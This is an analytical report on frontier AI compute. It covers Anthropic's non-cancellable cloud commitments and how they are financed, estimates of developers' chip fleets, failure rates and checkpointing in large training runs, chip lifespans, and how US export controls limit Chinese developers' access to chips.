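Anthropic committed to minimum spending with Google and Amazon, and it must pay even if it uses less. Reuters quoted the Google requirement in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." These contracts bind the buyer tightly, but capacity may still arrive late, or the supplier may put its own projects first. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the cloud companies, which also build rival models, could "prioritize their own compute needs", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

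Capacity under the SpaceXAI agreements started to arrive in May, the month the first of them became public, because Colossus 1 and its 220,000 Nvidia GPUs were already running. The initial firm periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the agreements could end in late April and late June. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. Seven months at that rate, from December to June, come to about $22 billion, which is roughly the most that Anthropic is certain to owe from December onwards, out of a headline figure of $120.5 billion.

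The training run in the 50,000-chip example also lasts ninety days. If SpaceXAI gave notice the day such a run started, Anthropic would barely have time to finish it and would then need other chips for later work. New long-term capacity takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, so the gap could last most of a year or longer.

SpaceXAI might want the chips back, because it trains its own Grok models. In the prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. But SpaceX also has a financial reason to keep renting out the chips. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic. According to an unconfirmed summary of an analyst meeting, which circulated in November, the deal would end by mid-2027. Elon Musk replied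 that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). As of mid-November, nobody had reported a cancellation notice.

Anthropic has also begun to lease chips separately from buildings, through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips for five years and places them in data centres that partners run for it. The building leases are much longer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites TeraWulf's July filing for a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery across 2027 and 2028. Such a lease could outlast several generations of chips, so Anthropic could keep the power connection when it replaces the hardware.

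### Why the totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's compute commitments at $518 billion, about $800 billion and $895.4 billion. These totals come from different dates and include different deals, but the published contract amounts are detailed enough to connect them:

| What changes | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Six partners in the confidential prospectus, reported 29 September | | $518.2 billion |
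| Add Nscale and Lambda | +$85.9 billion | $604.1 billion |
| SpaceXAI ceiling rises from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion | +$36.0 billion | $640.1 billion |
| Google and Microsoft minimums rise | +$16.9 billion | $657.0 billion |
| Add later TPU deliveries at the low estimate | +$125.0 billion | $782.0 billion |
| Remove TPU and AMD deals without fixed sums | −$145.0 billion | $637.0 billion |
| Google minimum rises again | +$6.8 billion | $643.8 billion |
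| Add everything else in Anthropic's own total, by subtraction | +$251.6 billion | $895.4 billion |

Tom's Hardware calculated a total of $782–807 billion from the October S-1, with the range depending on the estimate for later TPU deliveries. Anthropic first published its own total, $895.4 billion, in an amendment on 2 November. It raised this to $900.9 billion in another amendment on 10 November, partly because of the larger Microsoft deal. Forlini's $542–567 billion is also a partial count, which adds the later TPU deliveries to $417 billion of other deals.

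The last row assumes that Anthropic counted SpaceXAI at its ceiling. If it counted less, the remainder is larger. The remainder probably includes long leases, such as TeraWulf's, and contracts with smaller suppliers, including a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack, which builds data centres for Anthropic.

Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion, or 24%, of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in data center commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions that Anthropic or its suppliers have yet to meet, such as financing, buildings or regulatory approval. The SpaceXAI and Lambda contracts could account for up to $155 billion of that. In the confidential prospectus, the cancellable share was about 20%, which matches the combined size of the SpaceXAI and AMD deals.

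### Who finances the chips

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and IBTimes UK reports that it raised about $81.3 billion when it went public in November. It can cover the roughly $70.7 billion of its commitments due in the year to September 2027, but the following years are harder. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due before the end of 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Won't Touch Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO* (2026). That leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months after September 2027, or $117 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At that ratio, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to meet these commitments, three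 times its third-quarter pace.

Suppliers are lending to Anthropic, their own customer. Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion rent on Anthropic's largest equipment lease. They carry 9% interest and convert at 90% of the market price. They become more expensive if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, with interest rising to 13% and the conversion price falling to 85% of the market price.

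In October four financial firms also arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom will cover any shortfall below 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If $50 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion to bring the recovery up to $36.25 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $13.75 billion. The guarantee matters because used TPUs may be hard to lease to other customers. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said they carry more re-leasing risk than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them.

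Smaller suppliers depend more directly on investors' confidence. In November 2026 ServerNews reported that turbulence in the AI market had left Anthropic as the only company still in line to go public. Start-ups such as Nscale have to raise money before they can build, so expensive capital could delay the capacity they have promised. Anthropic pays Nscale only for what it delivers, so if Nscale falls behind, Anthropic keeps its cash but still lacks the chips.

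### Buying too little or too much

Anthropic has to commit to computing capacity more than a year before it knows how many customers it will have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described future demand for compute as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that "it's hard to avoid making a mistake".

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that staying at the frontier is "substantially dependent on our ability to secure compute". The newsletter thezvi judged the company profitable, put its commitments at roughly $800 billion and concluded that it "will need more". The premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in 2026 supports this view.

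Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the greater danger is overcommitment. Anthropic "is betting its entire existence on that optimism", he wrote in November. Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes much of the money whatever happens, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

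A developer that buys too few chips can see its next model suffer, because its customers and researchers compete for the same chips within months. Overbuying takes longer to do harm. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, and partner fees and marketing continued to take about 19% of it. Fixed commitments would then exceed revenue by about $163 billion through 2030, and the fees and marketing would add another $55 billion to the shortfall. The total would roughly equal Anthropic's September cash plus what it raised in November. Salaries would use up the money sooner, while cancelling the SpaceXAI contract would make it last longer. On these assumptions, Anthropic could still train for several years with chips it had already paid for, but it could run out of money around the end of the decade, or sooner if revenue fell.

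### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI may have committed more. By November 2025 it had announced over $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations, according to WTOP News, much of it for Stargate, a data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. Its partners bear part of the cost, so the figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI has filed for its own share sale only confidentially, so outsiders cannot check how much of the $1 trillion it could cancel. It is also trying to depend less on other companies' chips. In August it said that its own chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell (The Information, 2026).

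Google has a stronger position than either because it designs its own chips and can use them for its own models or rent them out. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* reports that Google agreed in October 2025 to give Anthropic access to up to a million TPUs. Google still depends on TSMC, Broadcom, electricity and builders, but no rival can cancel its access on 90 days' notice. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and if Anthropic stopped paying, Google could use the chips itself, since they are a type its researchers already train on.

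## What can a developer train with the hardware it already has?

Late deliveries matter less if a developer can train its next model on chips that are already running. A developer's hardware inventory is the working chips it owns or can use under contract at a given date. If nobody received another AI chip, the best-equipped developers could still do training runs larger than any that Epoch AI lists, but they could not keep enlarging those runs at the recent pace for much more than a year or two.

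### Five inventories

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing capacity that five developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column below adds an estimate of how much computation a tenth of each fleet could do in 90 days at 30% utilization, using 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | FLOP from a tenth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
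| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 7.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

For OpenAI, the calculation is 174,300 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 × 7,776,000 seconds (90 days), or about 8.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range gives 5.8 × 10²⁶ and 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even the lower figure exceeds the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4.

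Developers rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates them from other disclosures. OpenAI has said its data centres could supply 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, and divides the power by what each type draws. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts before cooling, and a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip with about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, needs about 2,090. This method gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar 1.64 million.

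The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from an investor memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, and Epoch AI has not determined which.

It is hard to estimate how much of their parent companies' computing power Google DeepMind and Meta's lab get. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that 69% were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those, though its share could have been anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta also uses its chips to choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets about half, but calls that estimate "unfortunately pretty rough". The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its owner, SpaceX,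 has disclosed chip counts for its Colossus sites. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only US-based developers so far, so it leaves out Chinese companies and their stockpiles.

All these figures count the chips a developer uses, whether it owns or rents them. Ownership would matter a great deal in a freeze, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and would keep them only as long as their contracts lasted. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google, unlike OpenAI, could roughly double its AI developer DeepMind's share by taking chips from its cloud customers and its other products, though this would do great harm to both.

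The inventories have grown since December 2025:

- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI infers that its capacity will more than triple, which would put it above 5 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that fleet could do about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.
- Anthropic added about 280,000 H100-equivalents by renting Colossus 1, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Together these would bring Anthropic to about 1.7 million. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a plan for 5 gigawatts in 2026, well above the 3.5 that Anthropic itself expects to exceed, and the two figures may count capacity differently.
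- SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million by the middle of the year, after subtracting Colossus 1. It was then due to lose another 280,000 or so when Google began renting from SpaceX in October. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* puts SpaceX's total capacity at 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September, with 2.5 to 3 expected by the end of the year, but tenants will use part of it.

### How much of a fleet one run can use

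About half of OpenAI's compute goes to research, so the 174,300 chips in the example would be a fifth of its research capacity. Ninety days on them would use about 5% of a year's research compute, well within what OpenAI has used for final runs before. A freeze would strain research compute, though, because customer demand would keep growing. Rental prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while supply was still expanding. Developers also can't reassign every chip. About a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude for customers of its cloud partners, and Anthropic may not control how those machines are used.

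Developers seldom use chips of different designs in the same training run, because all the chips must finish each step together, so the slowest hold up the rest, and software written for one design may not work on another. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It has built a coordination layer that distributes workloads among those and AMD's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, but sending separate jobs to suitable chips is much easier than spreading one job across all of them. The relevant figure for a single large run is the size of the largest group of matching chips in one place. Anthropic's was probably the Indiana campus, where Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, were running at the end of 2025. At 30% utilization, the whole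 campus could perform 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

A group that large rarely fits in one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Meta, describes a cluster in which a message to a GPU in another building takes 30 times as long as one to a GPU in the same rack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the US start-up Reflection AI, describes racks in which each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, about 18 times its bandwidth outside the rack. Reflection therefore kept the chips that exchange the most data in the same rack. It used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the run and left the other eight to do lower-priority work and replace failed machines.

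Reflection's model Beam also provides a check on the assumption that training reaches 30% of the chips' 8-bit peak. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. By the formula 6 × N × D, pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run used 6,144 GB300 chips (Nvidia's successor to the GB200), equivalent to about 15,500 H100s, for 21.9 days, so Reflection got less than 6% of their 8-bit peak. At that rate, a tenth of OpenAI's fleet would do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the figure in the table. Reflection trained mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, which explains a bit more than a factor of two of the shortfall. The rest comes from lower utilization (21% of the 16-bit peak at full speed) and lost time. OpenAI has far more practice and would probably do better, but 30% is an optimistic assumption.

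Reinforcement learning and training on long documents both reduce the output further. Reflection's utilization fell to 13.7% when it trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000. Part of that drop comes from the utilization measure, which omits the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another. In reinforcement learning, Reflection had four to five chips generating text for every chip updating the model. Reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, more than twice the chip time of pretraining.

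### Failures and lost time

In most large training runs, a single failed chip stops all the others. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that Meta's 2024 run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Hardware caused 78% of them, but Meta still kept effective training time above 90%.

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a more recent, recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. The table converts their counts, and Reflection's, to a common rate. The conversion assumes eight GPUs per server for Meta's later job and, for Beam, excludes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else.

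| Run | GPUs | Interruptions a day per 1,000 GPUs | Time between interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 0.47 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 0.29 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Solar Open | 480 | 0.89 | 56 hours | — |
| Beam | 6,144 | 0.83 | 4.7 hours | 77% |

The teams did not all count the same events, so small differences mean little, but the two runs on newer chips stopped about three times as often per GPU as Meta's later job. Practice is a likely reason. Meta's rate fell by about 40% between its two jobs. Faulty GPU computation also went from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to their work on specific faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Reflection changed its alert thresholds, checkpoint frequency and hardware checks before the last fifth of its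 run, and productive time rose from 73% to 92%. A developer that had to keep using the same chips for another year would probably lose less time to interruptions at first.

Chips that slow down are harder to find than chips that fail outright. Lablup's operators noticed slow servers only when they compared speeds across sessions. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all the times the operators took a server out of use. Slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to research that *MCCL* (2026) cites. Chips can also make arithmetic errors without warning, and Salpekar and colleagues found that these took hours or days to trace.

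Checkpoints limit the work lost to a failure, and a standard formula, the Young/Daly model, gives the best interval between them:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Solar Open's saves took about 18 seconds and its failures came 56.2 hours apart, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. The team saved every 2 hours 13 minutes in the main phase and lost about 2.2% of training time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. Each abnormal stop destroyed 0.98 hours of work on average. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at TikTok's parent company that saves after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead, partly by keeping backup copies on other machines. The company reached 97% productive time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

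Checkpoints don't shorten the restart itself. Reflection's job resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes but took another 50 to get back to 95% of full speed, so a typical restart took about an hour. In 19 cases the job crashed again before reaching that speed. At larger scale, restarts become the main source of lost training time. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. A restart takes up to 10 minutes, and at that length 44% of the time is left for training.

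Their solution is to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs. Each group trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the groups combine their results at every step. When a GPU fails, only its group drops out, while the others continue training. The group that dropped out then copies the current state from the others and contributes a zero for one step while it catches up. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%. Tests of the effect on model quality showed no significant loss, but they used only 256 GPUs.

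The 44% may be too pessimistic for a well-run cluster. At the per-GPU interruption rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes, and a 10-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training even without the new method. However, larger clusters may have more faults per GPU. *MCCL* cites an estimate that network link failures alone would stop a 100,000-GPU job in under half an hour, assuming each link lasts five years on average.

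### How long the chips last

An interruption rarely means that a chip has permanently failed. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU system, according to *Leto* (2026). Zeoli notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) that people often convert the 220 interruptions that faulty GPUs and their memory caused in Llama 3's training into an annual "failure rate" of 9%, but Meta was counting interruptions, not replacements.

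On a research cluster called Delta, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. At the higher rate, a fleet with no replacements would still have 96% of its chips after five years. But these rates are based on only six replaced cards, which works out at four A100s and two H100s, and the H100s had been running for only 146 days. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. IBM may have been counting failures of any component, but a developer limited to its existing chips would still need a steady supply of spare parts.

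Cloud companies have kept old chips in service for a long time. Google retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Hardware failure was not the reason in either case. Software support can end before the hardware stops working. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA programming tools in August 2025.

People also disagree about how long a chip stays worth running, and most of them have money at stake. Nvidia says its best GPUs can earn revenue for up to a decade, while some lenders assume three to four years, according to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks a cycle once put at four years is "probably" eight, and that Elon Musk says H100s now rent for more than they did when new. High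 rents are better evidence of a shortage than of durability, because a shortage raises the price of old and new chips alike. Rajgopal (2026) similarly argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays.

For training, power is probably the strongest reason to retire a working chip. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1.75 times as much power as a GB200 for the same peak arithmetic, so a developer short of power gains by replacing its H100s with GB200s. In a general freeze on chip supply, developers would keep using their H100s. A developer that alone stopped receiving chips would also still have its H100s, but it would fall behind rivals that could do more computation per megawatt with newer chips.

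### Getting more out of a fixed fleet

A developer could enlarge its training runs for a while by using more of its chips. A quarter of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet, running for nine months at the same 30%, would do 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 7.5 times the example. That is about 15 months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Using the entire fleet would add only about 10 more months and leave no chips for customers or experiments.

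After that, improvement would have to come from better methods. Engineering can provide some of it, mostly as one-time gains. Reflection cut the time for each pretraining step by 10% by replacing one small routine that was slowing communication between chips. The Solar Open team got a 13.7% speedup from fixing a mismatch between number formats. Developers that still train in 16-bit arithmetic could also move to 8-bit.

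Post-training probably offers more room for improvement, because a developer can apply new methods to a model it has already pretrained. Reflection AI found that Beam kept improving, with no sign of a plateau, as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning. Most of the chips in that stage generate text in small groups that do not need to synchronize with one another, so older or scattered chips that could not join a large pretraining run might still be useful. Epoch AI expects that companies could research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute. However, finding better methods takes experiments, which would compete with larger final runs for the same chips.

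## How do export controls affect Chinese developers' next models?

Chinese developers have worked under a partial freeze of this kind since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. US officials have changed the restrictions almost every year since, and from 2025 the Chinese government has also limited what its own companies may buy. A Chinese developer planning a large training run for next autumn has to guess what both governments will do to estimate how many chips it will have.

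### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export controls, stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to Chinese customers without a licence. Nvidia replaced them with variants that had slower links between chips, the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to both variants in October 2023. Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 for about a year, but the H800, the better training chip, for only about seven months. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's peak speed but plenty of fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them.

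In December 2024 BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. The restriction most affected Chinese chipmakers, who needed HBM for their own processors.

Nvidia stopped selling the H20 in China in April 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed an export licence for that chip as well. In July the government said it would grant the licences. That summer Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged large companies from buying it.

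President Trump went further in December 2025, saying Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and faster memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* judged it far better for training than any other chip then available in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their users, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

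In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation, called Hopper, to China, but gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

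That same week BIS brought into force a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In early December 2026 the position was this:

| Source of compute | US position | What Chinese developers can get |
|---|---|---|
| H200 and similar Hopper chips | Licence needed, decided case by case | Limited imports; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Blackwell data-centre chips, a newer generation | Not allowed | Some servers on the unofficial market |
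| RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card | Allowed | Perhaps 5–10% of what they ordered |
| Rented chips abroad, above about 750 H100s | Licence needed since 19 November | Existing arrangements can run until 17 February 2027 |
| Huawei and other domestic chips | Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment | Less than they want |

The table may soon be out of date. The US-China trade truce expires in January, and The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that on 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry again attacked the rule on rented chips. The ministry had already promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

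### Licensed chips that stopped at Hong Kong

In early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to two unnamed people quoted in a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That many H200s would roughly equal the whole fleet SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

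The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler had said in mid-July that hardly any had arrived, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, it would have received $4,000 for each. An eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 on the unofficial market a year ago, and at that price $2.4 billion would cover about 64,000 chips. The number sold is probably somewhat higher, because the server price includes other parts and a middleman's margin. Most of the stockpile may have reached Hong Kong without Nvidia recording a sale to China, or the sources may have been wrong about its size.

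Beijing's limit was tighter than Washington's for most of 2026. The US had cleared Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to Reuters reporting in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, one person told Reuters. Under the assumptions in the 50,000-chip example, 10,000 H200s would do about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or a twentieth of Grok 4's estimated total.

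Nvidia had already begun to lose the Chinese market when it stopped shipping H200 chips there. China had largely refused to accept deliveries, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The chips that are still easy to license are weaker. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, mainly for inference. According to one source in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, Nvidia had told partners to expect 5–10% of what they requested, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. These could help training indirectly by freeing H200s and H800s from serving customers.

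### Rented chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore, train a model on them remotely and bring home only the trained model. BIS had once advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule on remote access a significant policy shift. The law firm also notes that BIS had been asking Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, so a court may have to decide whether the agency had the authority to issue the rule.

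Since 19 November, the rule has required a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 rates about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

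A cluster of 758 H100s running for 90 days at 30% utilization would do about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure is about what Reflection AI's Beam took to pretrain, but well short of a frontier run. The 50,000-chip example is 66 times the limit. Splitting a run between sites would not help, because data centres that share workloads count as one. Routing it through a foreign customer would not either, because the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. It is less clear whether BIS will apply the limit to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, treats that as an open question.

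Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, exactly 90 days after the rule took effect. A pending application is not enough. A developer that started a three-month training run on the day the rule took effect could just finish it, but could not count on having the same machines for its next run.

Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the size of the data centre, unless the user's parent company is American. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video, if the provider files for it. This may help ByteDance, which could perhaps keep running its recommender systems on chips abroad and use more of its chips in China for training.

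Nobody has published how much capacity Chinese companies were renting. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Licensed sales to China were at an annual rate of $9.6 billion when they stopped. The forecast may include sales to non-Chinese customers in the five countries, but even if those sales make up half of it, rented chips were a bigger source of compute for Chinese developers than licensed ones. Kress expected no effect on Nvidia's total revenue, because other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

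### Old stock and the unofficial market

Chinese developers still have chips that they bought before each rule took effect. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's training runs on H800s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to them after October 2023. A developer that loses some of these chips has trouble buying replacements.

Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips, because prosecutions cover only the cases that are detected. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to a scheme that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At the server price above, that would be roughly 4,000 chips. BIS chose the five countries in its November rule because it saw a higher risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

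Prices suggest that supply falls well short of demand. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. At $112,500 per H200, a developer that ran the chip around the clock for four years would pay $3.21 an hour before electricity and buildings, compared with $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent an H100. At the same purchase price, 50,000 H200s would cost $5.6 billion, if that many were for sale.

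### What Huawei can make

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

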